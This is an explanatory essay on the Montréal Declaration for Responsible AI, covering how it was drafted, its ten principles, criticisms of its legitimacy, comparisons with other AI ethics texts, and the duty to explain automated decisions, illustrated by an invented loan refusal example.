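# The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI: explanation, oversight and appeal

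## What the Declaration is and how it was written

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* is a list of ten ethical principles for the people who build, sell, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The university launched it on 4 December 2018, after a year of workshops with citizens, researchers and professional groups, mostly in Québec, Canada. Signing is voluntary and open to anyone. The Declaration's subjects range from the energy use of data centres to the imitation of human voices, and include decisions that computer systems make about individual people.

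Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan and a computer system turns her down. The system has compared her file with those of past borrowers and given her a score below the bank's threshold. She may want reasons she can understand, so she knows whether the problem was her income, an old unpaid bill or a mistake in the file. She may also want someone at the bank to answer for the refusal, and a way to challenge it before a person with the power to change it. The refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or partly, and she is the affected person. The Declaration has detailed clauses on reasons and on human responsibility, but no express individual right of appeal.

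### Soft law and binding rules

What the woman can do with these clauses depends on whether they are soft law or binding rules. Soft law usually means published norms that nobody is legally required to follow, such as declarations, principles and recommendations. A binding rule is one that an authority can enforce, such as a statute, a ratified treaty, or a directive that government departments must obey. If a statute gives her a right to reasons and the bank ignores it, she can typically complain to a regulator or go to court. If the same right appears only in soft law, she can quote it to the bank or to a journalist, and the bank risks its reputation by refusing her. Refusing is more awkward for a bank that has signed the Declaration, because signing is a public promise, but the Declaration provides for no inspector, penalty or tribunal.

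Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting of the Montréal Declaration, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that it was non-binding and meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation (testimony on openparliament.ca). He compared it with the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research on human beings, which is also non-binding. The comparison was ambitious, since research ethics committees around the world rely on the Helsinki text. Dilhac said the next task was to turn the Montréal principles into industrial standards, including standards for AI in public administration, and into human rights for a digital society.

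### From the forum to the launch

Work on the Declaration began at the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which Université de Montréal held on 2 and 3 November 2017 with about 400 participants from AI, academia and government (Travers, *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI*, 2017). The forum closed with the release of a first draft, and the organisers invited the public to comment on it and add to it. A group of experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI had proposed the seven values on which the draft was based: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

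The university called the next phase "co-construction", meaning that experts and citizens would develop the text together. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, the organisers held 15 deliberation workshops over three months, and more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that there were more than 20 public events over eight months from February 2018, some in Paris and Brussels, plus an online consultation. The two figures are compatible if the smaller one covers only the first round of workshops, as the calendar in Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* suggests. It lists many sessions from 16 February to 27 April 2018, then none until September, when it lists activities with arts organisations, a workshop in Paris and a retreat with about 50 elected officials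 and employees from different unions.

The workshops had three stages. The scientific co-directors first explained what AI is, what ethical issues it raises and what they expected of the participants. People then split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator, and discussed a scenario set in 2025. Finally, they turned the problems they had found into recommendations for Québec. The scenarios covered education, health, smart cities, justice and the workforce. The method suits people without technical training because they can debate a concrete situation without knowing how the software works.

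Participants at one of the education tables discussed an elementary school class in which AlterEgo, an AI that assists the teacher, detects children with learning disabilities and recommends ways of teaching them. They asked how long the school had been collecting data on its pupils, who had access to the data, and whether a child would have to live with "his profile" for his entire life as a student. They also saw a real risk of discrimination. The group selected a proposal for training in digital literacy, which it considered crucial because professionals, students and parents should all understand the consequences of using data.

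The final text has clauses that match both parts of that conversation. Clause 2.4 covers digital and media literacy, and clause 7.4 requires AI systems to avoid using data to lock people into a user profile, especially in fields such as education, justice or business. The match is some evidence that the workshop discussions influenced the drafting, though experts who already worried about profiling could have written the same clauses anyway.

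Participants at one smart-city table, at least, asked for binding rules. They wanted an overhaul of the Consumer Protection Act and a right for users to configure connected objects. Their scenario concerned a couple whose menu-planning appliance, refrigerator, watches and phones recorded their sleep, their energy expenditure and the fat they ate, and passed the data to their health insurer. This raised the question of whether a family dinner of burgers and fries would increase their premium.

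The university published the results of the deliberations on 14 June 2018. The finished Declaration was launched on 4 December at the Société des arts technologiques, a Montréal arts venue, before about 500 people, according to Bengio (2018), in *The Montréal Declaration*. Yoshua Bengio, one of its authors, is a computer scientist at the university and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. He wrote that the principles should form the basis for new rules and laws.

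### Who wrote the text and what the public could change

The Declaration credits 18 people and describes its text as the work of a scientific team from several disciplines and universities that "draws on" a citizen consultation and a dialogue with experts and stakeholders. Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design who led the citizen deliberations, were the scientific co-directors. The others include philosophers, computer scientists, law professors, a public health professor, a professor of library science and a doctoral student in bioethics. All worked in Québec except Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Joëlle Pineau worked at McGill University and also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal. Nobody is credited as representing a union, a citizens' association or a group of affected persons. The money and institutional backing also came from the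 research community. Dilhac named the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) as supporters.

In the first phase, the organisers of the Declaration fixed the seven values and then invited the public to contribute to the principles and recommendations. Meetup's *AI Ethics*, for example, advertised a working session on the first draft as part of a series of evening meetings. Participants were to choose one of two values, knowledge or democracy, discuss it in groups for 50 minutes, and then spend half an hour presenting summaries and comments.

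The final Declaration also changed the headings. It kept well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility from the first draft, replaced justice with equity, and added solidarity, diversity inclusion, prudence and sustainable development. Dilhac told the committee that other documents had no principle of solidarity. Knowledge no longer has its own heading, but scattered clauses cover digital literacy, open research and access to knowledge.

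The draft was open to real change during the year, but it is harder to say whose input changed it. The authors also had advice from a panel of experts, online survey results and written proposals, and they decided what to do with all of it.

### The ten principles in outline

Each principle consists of a headline sentence and a set of numbered clauses. There are 62 clauses in all, which Dilhac rounded to 60 in his testimony, and 35 policy recommendations accompany them. The headlines come to this:

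1. Well-being: AI systems must permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. Respect for autonomy: AI must respect people's autonomy and aim to increase their control over their lives and surroundings.
3. Protection of privacy and intimacy: AI systems and systems that collect data must not intrude on private life.
4. Solidarity: the development of AI must be compatible with the bonds among people and between generations.
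5. Democratic participation: AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and must face democratic scrutiny, debate and control.
6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. Diversity inclusion: AI must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choice of how to live.
8. Prudence: everyone involved in developing AI must try to foresee its harmful consequences and take steps to avoid them.
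9. Responsibility: AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings when decisions must be made.
10. Sustainable development: the development and use of AI must ensure strong environmental sustainability.

Some of the Declaration's clauses set goals for a whole society, such as eliminating relationships of domination between groups (6.2), while others describe a property that an auditor could test in a single product, such as whether a chatbot's user can easily tell that it is not a person (5.9). The Declaration also alternates between "must" and "should" without explaining the difference.

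### The rules of interpretation

The Montréal Declaration introduces its principles with a short reading guide, which concedes that they "remain general and abstract" and explains how to apply them. The principles are not ranked, although circumstances may give one more weight than another. Different interpretations are possible, but each must be coherent, so that no conflict between the principles prevents their application. As a general rule, one principle's field of application sets the limits of another's. The principles reflect the moral and political culture of the society that produced them, and the Declaration offers them as a basis for dialogue with other cultures.

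Dilhac gave the committee an example of how to weigh the principles. Privacy is in general a matter of human dignity. In medicine, however, the privacy principle may count for less if using the data helps improve patients' health, as the well-being principle demands, and each patient consents to the collection and use of the data, as the autonomy principle demands. Because the other principles determine when privacy may count for less, privacy rules may differ between sectors, for example between banks and hospitals.

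The method works less well when two clauses conflict. Under clause 5.10, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Under clause 8.2, it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. The reading rules suggest that prudence limits openness here, which is sensible, but the Declaration doesn't specify who decides how probable the misuse is. A court or regulator would eventually settle such a question about a statute, whereas each signatory interprets the Declaration for itself. A lender could therefore put far more weight on protecting its scoring method than on explaining it, and claim to be reading the principles in light of its circumstances.

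The Declaration's principles are ethical, but the guide allows them to be translated into political language and interpreted legally. The Declaration describes itself as "an open guidance document", to be revised as knowledge, techniques and users' experience develop.

### Where reasons and human decisions belong

Two of the Declaration's ten principles cover most of what concerns the loan applicant. Principle 5, democratic participation, covers her interest in reasons. It includes intelligibility, which means that a suitably trained human can understand a system's operations, and justification, which means reasons in ordinary language that name the most important factors and parameters of a decision. It also includes notice, which means telling people that an AI system made a decision about them or is talking to them, and public scrutiny, in which authorities, stakeholders and citizens check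 AI systems. With ten clauses, it is the longest principle. Principle 9 covers her interest in a responsible human. Clause 9.2 requires a human final decision, which means that a person rather than the system settles the case, where time and circumstance permit.

The placement of the clauses affects how they read. The clause on reasons could have gone under respect for autonomy, on the ground that people need to understand a decision in order to steer their own lives. Under democratic participation, the applicant is one audience among several, alongside public authorities, stakeholders and citizens at large, and the emphasis is on keeping powerful systems under collective control. Principle 9 likewise starts from the duty of the people who make decisions, who may not hand their responsibility to a machine. Neither principle starts from a claim that the applicant holds against the bank. Because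 the principles are to be read as a coherent whole, she can combine principle 5 with principle 2 and argue that her autonomy requires the reasons, but this rule gives her no procedure for pressing the argument.

### The Declaration since 2018

Both individuals and organisations can sign through the Declaration's website. Université de Montréal's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* gives a total of 306 signatories. They include AI companies such as Imagia and BrainBox AI, the university's hospital centre, the professional order of Québec's notaries, Canada's National Research Council and bodies from Belgium, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The Commission d'accès à l'information, which oversees privacy law in Québec and has binding powers, also signed the non-binding text. Another signatory is the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich", which represents a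 district of Vilnius that declared itself a republic partly as a joke. The total is a weak measure of commitment because signing brings no duty to report and no audit, and a small consultancy counts as much as a national research agency.

The university has also funded small projects that put the principles into practice. Two projects won funding in March 2023, and in December Université de Montréal announced $13,276 for HAND-AI, a project to improve access to AI for people with disabilities. Other institutions have built tools based on the Declaration. Université de Montréal's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* includes a guide to responsible innovation, which the university's hospital centre launched in March 2022, and a grid of ethical questions for AI professionals and policymakers, which researchers at OBVIA, a Québec observatory on the social effects of AI, based on the ten principles.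 Such tools may affect daily practice more than the signatures do, because developers can work through a set of questions more easily than they can apply a principle such as solidarity.

Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the version now on the website, still consists of the ten principles of 2018, though translations have brought the number of languages to ten. Université de Montréal (2022), a report on the first four years based on a consultation of authors, partners and signatory organisations, set priorities for future action, and in February 2023 a laboratory attached to the university held an international roundtable on the Declaration. Neither led to a new version. The glossary is now dated, since its example of a machine that produces realistic images is the generative adversarial network, which newer methods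 have largely displaced. The authors' call for revision was based on the exponential pace of innovation in AI, and by that reasoning a new edition is overdue.

### The dispute over legitimacy

Université de Montréal has claimed that the workshops provide democratic legitimacy as well as good advice. Its website describes recommendations with "strong democratic legitimacy", and the reading guide lists stronger legitimacy among the advantages of deliberation. Dilhac gave the parliamentary committee three arguments for consulting citizens as well as experts. First, AI concerns everyone, so everyone must have an opportunity to speak about its deployment. Second, AI raises dilemmas that involve many values, and in a diverse society experts can clarify these dilemmas but have no authority to resolve them alone. Third, the deployment of AI needs public trust, which only a participatory process can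 sustain, though he added that participation alone is not sufficient.

Those arguments support holding a consultation, but whether this one earned the legitimacy the university claimed depends on who came and what they could decide. Of the 14 dated sessions between February and April 2018, eight were "citizen cafés" in libraries, two took place inside an undergraduate course at the university, and one was at a winter school with about thirty students. The other three were at a museum, at the arts venue that later hosted the launch, and at Haïti House, a community centre. Sessions like these can reach a wider range of people than a panel of experts, and libraries in several towns and neighbourhoods were a reasonable choice. But they draw people who choose to come or whose course requires it, which does not produce a representative sample of Quebecers.

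The agenda is the more serious difficulty. Experts chose the seven starting values, and in the last stage of each workshop participants had to imagine recommendations that would "allow a responsible rollout" of AI in Québec. Someone who thought a school should not have AlterEgo at all could say so at the table, but the exercise presupposed a rollout. Dilhac's third argument has the same slant, since he values public trust as a condition for deploying the technology.

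The sharpest criticism has come from three sociologists in Québec. *How to translate artificial intelligence* (Roberge, Senneville and Morin, 2020) treats the Declaration as a prime example of how stakeholders set the terms of the debate on ethical AI "while avoiding substantive commitment". Their chapter on Montréal's AI industry, *Deep Learning's Governmentality*, calls co-construction "a malleable, if not shallow, signifier", a phrase that can mean whatever its user needs. The sociologists found the principles abstract and in places naive, and singled out the clause on eliminating domination as at odds with the economics of the industry. They also saw the Declaration as part of a wider pattern of using talk of ethics and self-regulation to keep legislation away.

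Their evidence is more relevant to some of these charges than to others. It consists of 12 interviews with machine learning specialists, four with science journalists, and more than 400 articles from the local press. This material can show how the leaders of the field justified themselves in public, but it reveals much less about what happened at the workshop tables. The Declaration's text is enough to support the charge of abstraction, which the reading guide concedes. The charge of avoiding legislation is harder to reconcile with what Bengio and Dilhac, two of the Declaration's authors, said. Bengio wrote that governments would have to force businesses to use techniques that reduce discrimination. Dilhac told the parliamentarians that industry must stop wanting to write ethical principles in place of citizens and experts, or laws in place of parliaments. The Declaration could still have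 delayed legislation against its authors' wishes, and only the later history of the laws can show whether it did.

Université de Montréal, which convened the public to discuss the ethics of AI, stood to gain from AI's growth. Guy Breton, then its rector, co-chaired the committee that advised the Québec government on AI. In May 2018, a few weeks after the last of the spring workshops, that committee's strategy recommended $80 million over five years for Mila, an AI research institute that the university had helped to found and whose scientific director was Bengio. In *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, Colleret and Gingras (2020) mapped the 88 people who ran or advised the main publicly funded AI bodies in September 2019. They found that Bengio had direct links to 77 of them; the next most connected people had 43. Colleret and Gingras wrote about research funding and did not accuse anyone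 of breaking the law.

That interest did not keep unwelcome demands out of the Declaration. Clause 5.3, for instance, requires even privately owned code to be accessible to the relevant authorities for verification. Critics can object that such a demand places little burden on developers while nobody can enforce it, which was largely true in 2018. Several hundred people from outside the laboratories discussed the draft in workshops, and the finished text takes up some of their concerns. A democratic mandate would also have required participants who represented the wider population and had a say over the final wording, which 18 specialists wrote.

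## Other AI declarations and how much they agree

Université de Montréal was one of many organisations writing AI principles at the time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Thirty-four came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and one, the Montréal Declaration, came from Canada. None came from African or South American countries, except through international organisations.

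How far these texts agree matters to anyone who wants to rely on one of them. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan can more easily dismiss one university's opinion about what it owes the applicant than a demand made independently by companies, governments and human rights groups.

### Six texts to set beside the Declaration

Six other texts make useful comparisons because they come from very different issuers. All six are soft law.

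| Text | Issuer | Date | Addressees | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation | January 2017 | None specified | Voluntary statement, open to signature |
| Toronto Declaration | Access Now and Amnesty International, two human rights organisations | May 2018 | States and private companies | Non-binding, but based on human rights treaties that do bind states |
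| Universal Guidelines for AI | The Public Voice, a civil society coalition | October 2018 | Institutions and governments | Non-binding |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed | April 2019 | All stakeholders | Non-binding expert advice |
| OECD AI Principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Governments, and those who develop or operate AI | Recommendation: not legally binding, but a political commitment by the governments that adhere to it |
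| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture | November 2021 | Mainly member states, but also companies and others | Recommendation: not legally binding, though member states are expected to report on what they have done |

None of the six declarations gives the loan applicant a right to enforce, but some involve stronger commitments than others. A government that adheres to the OECD principles has made a commitment to other governments, which can ask about its progress. The Asilomar principles came out of a conference of AI researchers and don't specify who should carry them out, so a bank could endorse all 23 without knowing which ones it was responsible for. The Toronto Declaration, which covers equality and discrimination in machine learning, is not binding itself but is based on existing law, so a state that ignores it may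 be breaching a treaty.

The Asilomar, Toronto and Universal texts came out before the final Montréal Declaration of December 2018, and the other three came out after it, which matters for any claim about influence.

### How researchers count agreement

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of principles using a simple keyword search. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and transparency, and used software to add words with similar meanings. They marked a topic as covered if a text contained any of its words even once.

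Anyone can repeat such a count, but the results depend on the keyword lists. The list for transparency included "explainable", "intelligible" and "audit", so a text about making systems understandable to engineers scored the same as one about opening them to inspectors. "Human control" counted towards safety. None of the ten original lists had a word for appeal, redress or remedy, so the study did not measure them. The method also has trouble with words that have two meanings. Zeng and colleagues noted that "race" referred to an arms race in the Asilomar principles and to ethnicity in a trade union's text.

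Jobin and colleagues relied on human readers instead. They collected documents from four online lists, Google searches and the references in texts they had already found, and kept adding new ones until 23 April 2019. One researcher then labelled every relevant passage without a fixed list of categories, which produced 3,457 labels. Two researchers grouped the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles into 11 principles.

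Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in six, so Dilhac was nearly right when he told Canadian parliamentarians that other documents had no such principle.

The figure of 73 covers the whole transparency group, not just explanation. The group included explainability and interpretability, but also "communication", "disclosure" and "showing", so a company that promised only to disclose how it used data could qualify. Appeal is even harder to find in the results. Jobin and colleagues put "challenge", "redress", "remedy" and "reversibility" under justice and fairness, together with bias, diversity and equal access, and gave no separate total for any of these or for human review.

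The review's passage on justice cites six documents for the possibility of appealing against or challenging decisions, seven for redress and two for remedy. The Toronto Declaration appears under both redress and remedy, so this gives a rough estimate of 14 documents, or one in six. The true number could be higher, because the review does not cite every document it counted. For transparency, it counted 73 documents but cites only 49 in its discussion. Even so, the total of 68 documents for justice and fairness does not show broad support for a right of appeal.

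Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, treated these demands separately. The researchers, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, chose 36 prominent documents rather than trying to find them all, read them by hand, and sorted their contents into 47 principles under eight themes. One theme combined transparency and explainability, and the other seven included privacy, fairness and human control of technology. They counted a theme as present if a document contained any of the principles under it, but they also reported a separate figure for each principle.

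Far fewer documents include the demands that are more useful to an individual. Explainability appeared in 78% of the 36 documents, the ability to appeal in 22%, human review of an automated decision in 17%, and a remedy for an automated decision in 11% (four documents). On this evidence, the Montréal Declaration is typical of its time in covering explanation at length but leaving out an express right of appeal.

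Both studies predate the UNESCO Recommendation of 2021 and the OECD's 2024 revision of its principles, and the search by Jobin and colleagues ended a month before the OECD first adopted them. A larger review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), covered 200 documents and sorted their content into 17 principles. Transparency again came first, appearing in more than 80% of the documents. The review grouped explainability and the ability to audit a system under transparency, so it did little to separate the different demands, despite covering more than twice as many documents as either earlier study.

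### Which Montréal text the studies counted

Two of these studies did not count the final version of the Declaration, which people can sign today. Zeng and colleagues cite the 2017 draft for public comment. Jobin and colleagues date their Montréal entry to 3 November 2017, the day the forum closed, although they visited the Declaration's website in February 2019, after the final version came out.

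Their review confirms that they used the draft. It attributes to the Declaration a concern for "all sentient creatures", which is the draft's wording, while the 2018 text has "all sentient beings". The six documents it cites on solidarity also do not include the Declaration, even though the 2018 text has a whole principle on the subject.

The review's use of the draft has little effect on its totals, because the Declaration is only one of 84 documents, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the review as evidence of what the Declaration contains. The draft had a short statement for each of its seven values, and the numbered clauses on intelligibility, justification and the human final decision appear only in the later text. Fjeld and colleagues used the December 2018 version, so their study is safer to cite on this point.

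### What a shared word proves

The Asilomar principles and the Universal Guidelines call for transparency, and Jobin and colleagues cite both under that heading. The Asilomar clause on "failure transparency" reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." The Universal Guidelines give all individuals "the right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them".

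The two clauses lead to different results for the woman whose bank refused her a loan. Under the Asilomar clause, someone must first establish that the system caused harm, and a refusal that correctly applied the bank's lending policy might not count. If it did count, the bank could comply by having an engineer investigate privately, because the clause does not mention telling her anything. The Universal Guidelines entitle her to the basis of the decision whether or not anything went wrong.

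Zeng and colleagues wrote that people may want transparency to check that a decision was fair, or to make a system safer and easier to control. They credited the Asilomar principles with separating these aims, in one clause about failures and another about court decisions, while most texts covered only one aim or mixed the two. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers also differed in what they wanted disclosed, which ranged from source code to a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it and the money invested in it.

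In *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues compared the counting studies and reached a harsher verdict. They argued that most codes agree on values such as privacy, transparency and accountability but diverge when someone has to apply them to a particular product. They also warned that such open-ended codes encourage "cherry-picking", in which a developer chooses whichever value suits a decision already made. They were criticising codes for software engineers, who need more detailed guidance than a legislature does, but a bank could choose between the two transparency clauses above in the same way.

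The counts also give every document equal weight, so a start-up's web page counts as much as a statement by the leaders of the G7. Some issuers are counted more than once. The 84 documents include three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, two versions of the same guidelines from an engineers' association, and two texts each from Microsoft, IBM and Intel. Jobin and colleagues read documents in five European languages and acknowledged that their collection may lean towards English. The issuers could also read and borrow from each other, so a phrase that appears in 70 documents may have started in five.

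The counts still have some value because they show which subjects the drafters thought they had to mention. By 2019, a company that published principles without mentioning transparency would have stood out. The counts are also more reliable for what documents omit than for what they include. Coders using a generous scheme can count two different demands as agreement, but they will seldom miss a demand that is plainly stated. The finding that fewer than a quarter of prominent documents mentioned appeal is therefore stronger evidence than the finding that more than three-quarters mentioned explanation.

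### Declarations in 2026

Governments are still writing AI declarations, now with far more signatures. The most recent large one, adopted at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, contains far less about individual decisions. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the summit was the fourth in a global series, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South.

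Sources differ on the number of endorsements. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, reported 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. The text published by an Indian embassy under the name of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91. Late endorsements would explain the difference. The list is remarkable because it includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Canada and the European Union.

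The declaration requires little of those that endorsed it. It has seven themes, among them skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and wider access to computing resources, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It mostly "takes note of" or "recognizes" projects such as a shared library of technical tools for trustworthy AI. The section on trust refers to security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention transparency, explanation, human oversight or appeal, so unlike the six older texts, it contains nothing that a refused loan applicant could quote.

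The summit's purpose partly explains the omission. Its organisers wanted to spread the benefits of AI to countries that have few data centres and little training in the field, and a text on that subject need not cover credit scoring. But trustworthy AI was one of the summit's seven themes, and the wording on it is less substantial than what the OECD's members had accepted in 2019. Including so many governments probably weakened the wording, because governments that disagree about individual rights can more easily agree to take note of a toolkit.

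The United Kingdom wants the next international text to centre on human control. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the proposed contents.

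Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government has put this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Supporters can argue that no single country can control systems that companies build and sell across borders. But people in Britain will wait longer for new binding rules while the government negotiates a compact that may be voluntary.

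The compact is still a proposal, and its key phrase, like "transparency", needs to be read carefully. Burnham wants people to remain able to direct increasingly powerful AI systems, whereas the Montréal Declaration's human final decision is about who settles an individual case. A bank could have complete control of its scoring system, with staff able to correct it or switch it off at any moment, and still turn down a loan without anyone looking at the application.

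## Explanation: systems their makers understand and reasons people can follow

Two clauses in the Declaration's fifth principle deal with explanation. Under clause 5.1, the creators of a system must be able to understand how it works if its decisions affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation. Under clause 5.2, such decisions "should always be justifiable" in language understood by the people who use the system or live with the results. A justification has to reveal "the most important factors and parameters shaping the decision", and it should take the form we would demand of a human who made the same kind of decision.

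The Montréal Declaration adds in its glossary that intelligibility extends to a system's "mathematical model and the processes that determine it", and that a justified decision needs "non-trivial reasons".

The wording could let a reluctant bank limit what it explains to loan applicants. Clause 5.2 uses "should", whereas clause 5.1 uses "must". It calls for a justification that users "or" those subject to the consequences can understand, so the bank could argue that its loan officers are the users and only they need to understand it. The bank could also argue that a decision is "justifiable" if it can explain it on request, without sending every refused applicant a letter. Read together with the autonomy principle, however, the clause favours making the justification understandable to applicants too.

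### Meeting one demand without the other

A system can be intelligible without justifying its decisions. Anyone can understand a lottery's random draw, but the loser gets no reason for losing. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, simulates many continuations of a game and plays the move it visited most often. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, quotes a technical description of this procedure and points out that a trained reader can follow it without learning which features of a move counted in its favour. A bank would be giving much the same kind of explanation if it told an applicant that her file statistically resembled those of people who had defaulted.

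A bank may also be able to explain a decision to the person it affects when the system's makers can't fully explain how the system reached it. A large neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, set by training on examples, and its makers may be unable to trace how those numbers produced a particular refusal. The bank can still rerun the woman's file with less debt, a longer employment record or a different address, and see which edits change the result. If debt and short employment account for most of it, a loan officer can tell her so in plain words. The bank could then reasonably claim to satisfy clause 5.2, even though its system still failed clause 5.1.

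### A refused loan in numbers

There can be more than one way to explain a system's decision, even when everyone can see how the system works. In an invented example, a bank uses a points table in which every applicant starts at 50 and needs 60 for a loan. One woman's income adds 8 points and her years with the bank add 6. Her debt subtracts 15, her short time in her current job 12, and her postal code 3. She ends up with 34, so the bank refuses her the loan.

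Debt is the largest negative factor, so a letter listing the most important factors would put it first. She might reasonably conclude that she should pay off the debt and apply again. If she did, and nothing else had changed, she would score 49 and be refused again.

| Deductions removed | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | Refused |
| Postal code | 37 | Refused |
| Short employment | 46 | Refused |
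| Debt | 49 | Refused |
| Short employment and postal code | 49 | Refused |
| Debt and postal code | 52 | Refused |
| Debt and short employment | 61 | Approved |

She needs another 26 points to get from 34 to 60, and the only pair of deductions that adds up to 26 is debt and short employment. She would therefore have to clear the debt and also stay in her job for longer. An explanation of what would change the result is called a counterfactual explanation. It differs from the list of factors, which describes how the bank arrived at 34.

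Read literally, clause 5.2 requires only the list, because it refers to what shaped the decision and does not mention what would have changed it. There are two arguments that it also requires the counterfactual. One relies on the word "parameters", which in a points table could include the size of each deduction and the pass mark. If the bank disclosed those, she could work out the table above herself. That only works for simple systems, because in a neural network the effect of debt may depend on income, age and many other factors, and no applicant could calculate it. The other argument relies on the comparison with a human. If a loan officer told her that she owed too much, she would ask whether paying it off would be enough, and most people would expect an honest answer. Both arguments are reasonable, but a bank that sent only the list would still comply with the clause's wording.

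The postal code would probably appear in neither explanation. At 3 points it is the smallest deduction, and removing it is not part of the easiest way to get approved. Yet the public may want to know about it most, because a postal code can stand in for ethnicity or class. It can also decide the outcome for another applicant. If she has 62 points before the postal code deduction, she ends up with 59, and the bank refuses her a loan that it would have given her in another neighbourhood. A clause about the most important factors in each case is therefore a poor way to find a small, improper factor that affects thousands of cases.

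"Justification" also has a weaker meaning in the glossary than in ordinary speech, where a justified decision has good reasons behind it. The glossary requires only that reasons motivate the decision and that someone can express them, so a refusal motivated by the applicant's neighbourhood counts as justified. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who makes a move because it makes the board look balanced. That reason explains the move but does not justify it, even if the move is the best one available.

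In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw this distinction in philosophers' terms, between motivating reasons, which led to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in its favour. They defend justifiability as a goal separate from explainability, partly because critics dismiss many computer-generated explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further and argue that justifiable algorithms are more useful than transparent ones to people who want to challenge a decision. The Declaration uses "justification" for what these philosophers would mostly call explanation, and addresses the quality of the reasons in other clauses, such as 6.1 on discrimination.

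### Why a bank would owe anyone reasons

Jocelyn Maclure, one of the Declaration's authors, was a professor of philosophy at Université Laval and president of Québec's commission on ethics in science and technology when it came out. In 2021 Maclure published a fuller defence of explanation than the Declaration itself contains. It draws on public reason, an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls. In a society whose members disagree about religion and morality, those who exercise power should be able to defend it with reasons that others can assess without sharing their convictions. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

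1. Automated decisions can affect people's well-being, rights and opportunities.
2. Whoever makes decisions with such effects owes the people concerned reasons that they can understand and assess.
3. An organisation that automates a decision has chosen to do so, and it still owes the reasons.
4. An organisation that cannot explain its system's decisions cannot supply those reasons.
5. Organisations should therefore have to demonstrate that they can explain and justify their automated decisions.

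Maclure wanted this to be a legal duty, and parts of it now are in some places. The argument also fits clause 5.2's place under democratic participation, because on this view members of a free society owe one another reasons.

Step 2 is the most open to dispute. Rawls wrote about public reason chiefly for judges, officials and citizens debating fundamental political questions, not for private banks. The step is easy to accept when a government office cuts off someone's benefits. Applying it to a bank also requires that access to credit affect people's opportunities enough to make the bank's power a public matter. That is plausible where there are few lenders and they use similar scores, since the woman cannot easily borrow elsewhere, but less plausible where she has many lenders to choose from.

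*Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence*, a direct reply to Maclure, accepts public reason as a standard but denies that it leads to step 5. It argues that, at least for lower-risk medical systems, rigorous performance tests and expert public bodies can provide the accountability that public reason requires, even if nobody can explain a particular output. This is a serious objection in medicine, where the patient and the doctor both want the correct diagnosis and a well-tested tool serves them both. Lending is different because the bank and the applicant have partly opposed interests. A regulator's approval would give the applicant a reason to accept that banks may use the score, but it would not give her a reason for the refusal of her own application.

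Maclure also placed the duty on organisations rather than software. They can fulfil it with an algorithm that people can interpret, or with social and institutional arrangements, which Maclure in many cases considered more trustworthy than technical fixes. A bank could, for example, publish its lending criteria and have an officer check the file and write out the reasons for each refusal. On that view, clause 5.2 sets the obligation and clause 5.1 gives only one way to meet it.

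### A principle aimed at the wrong thing

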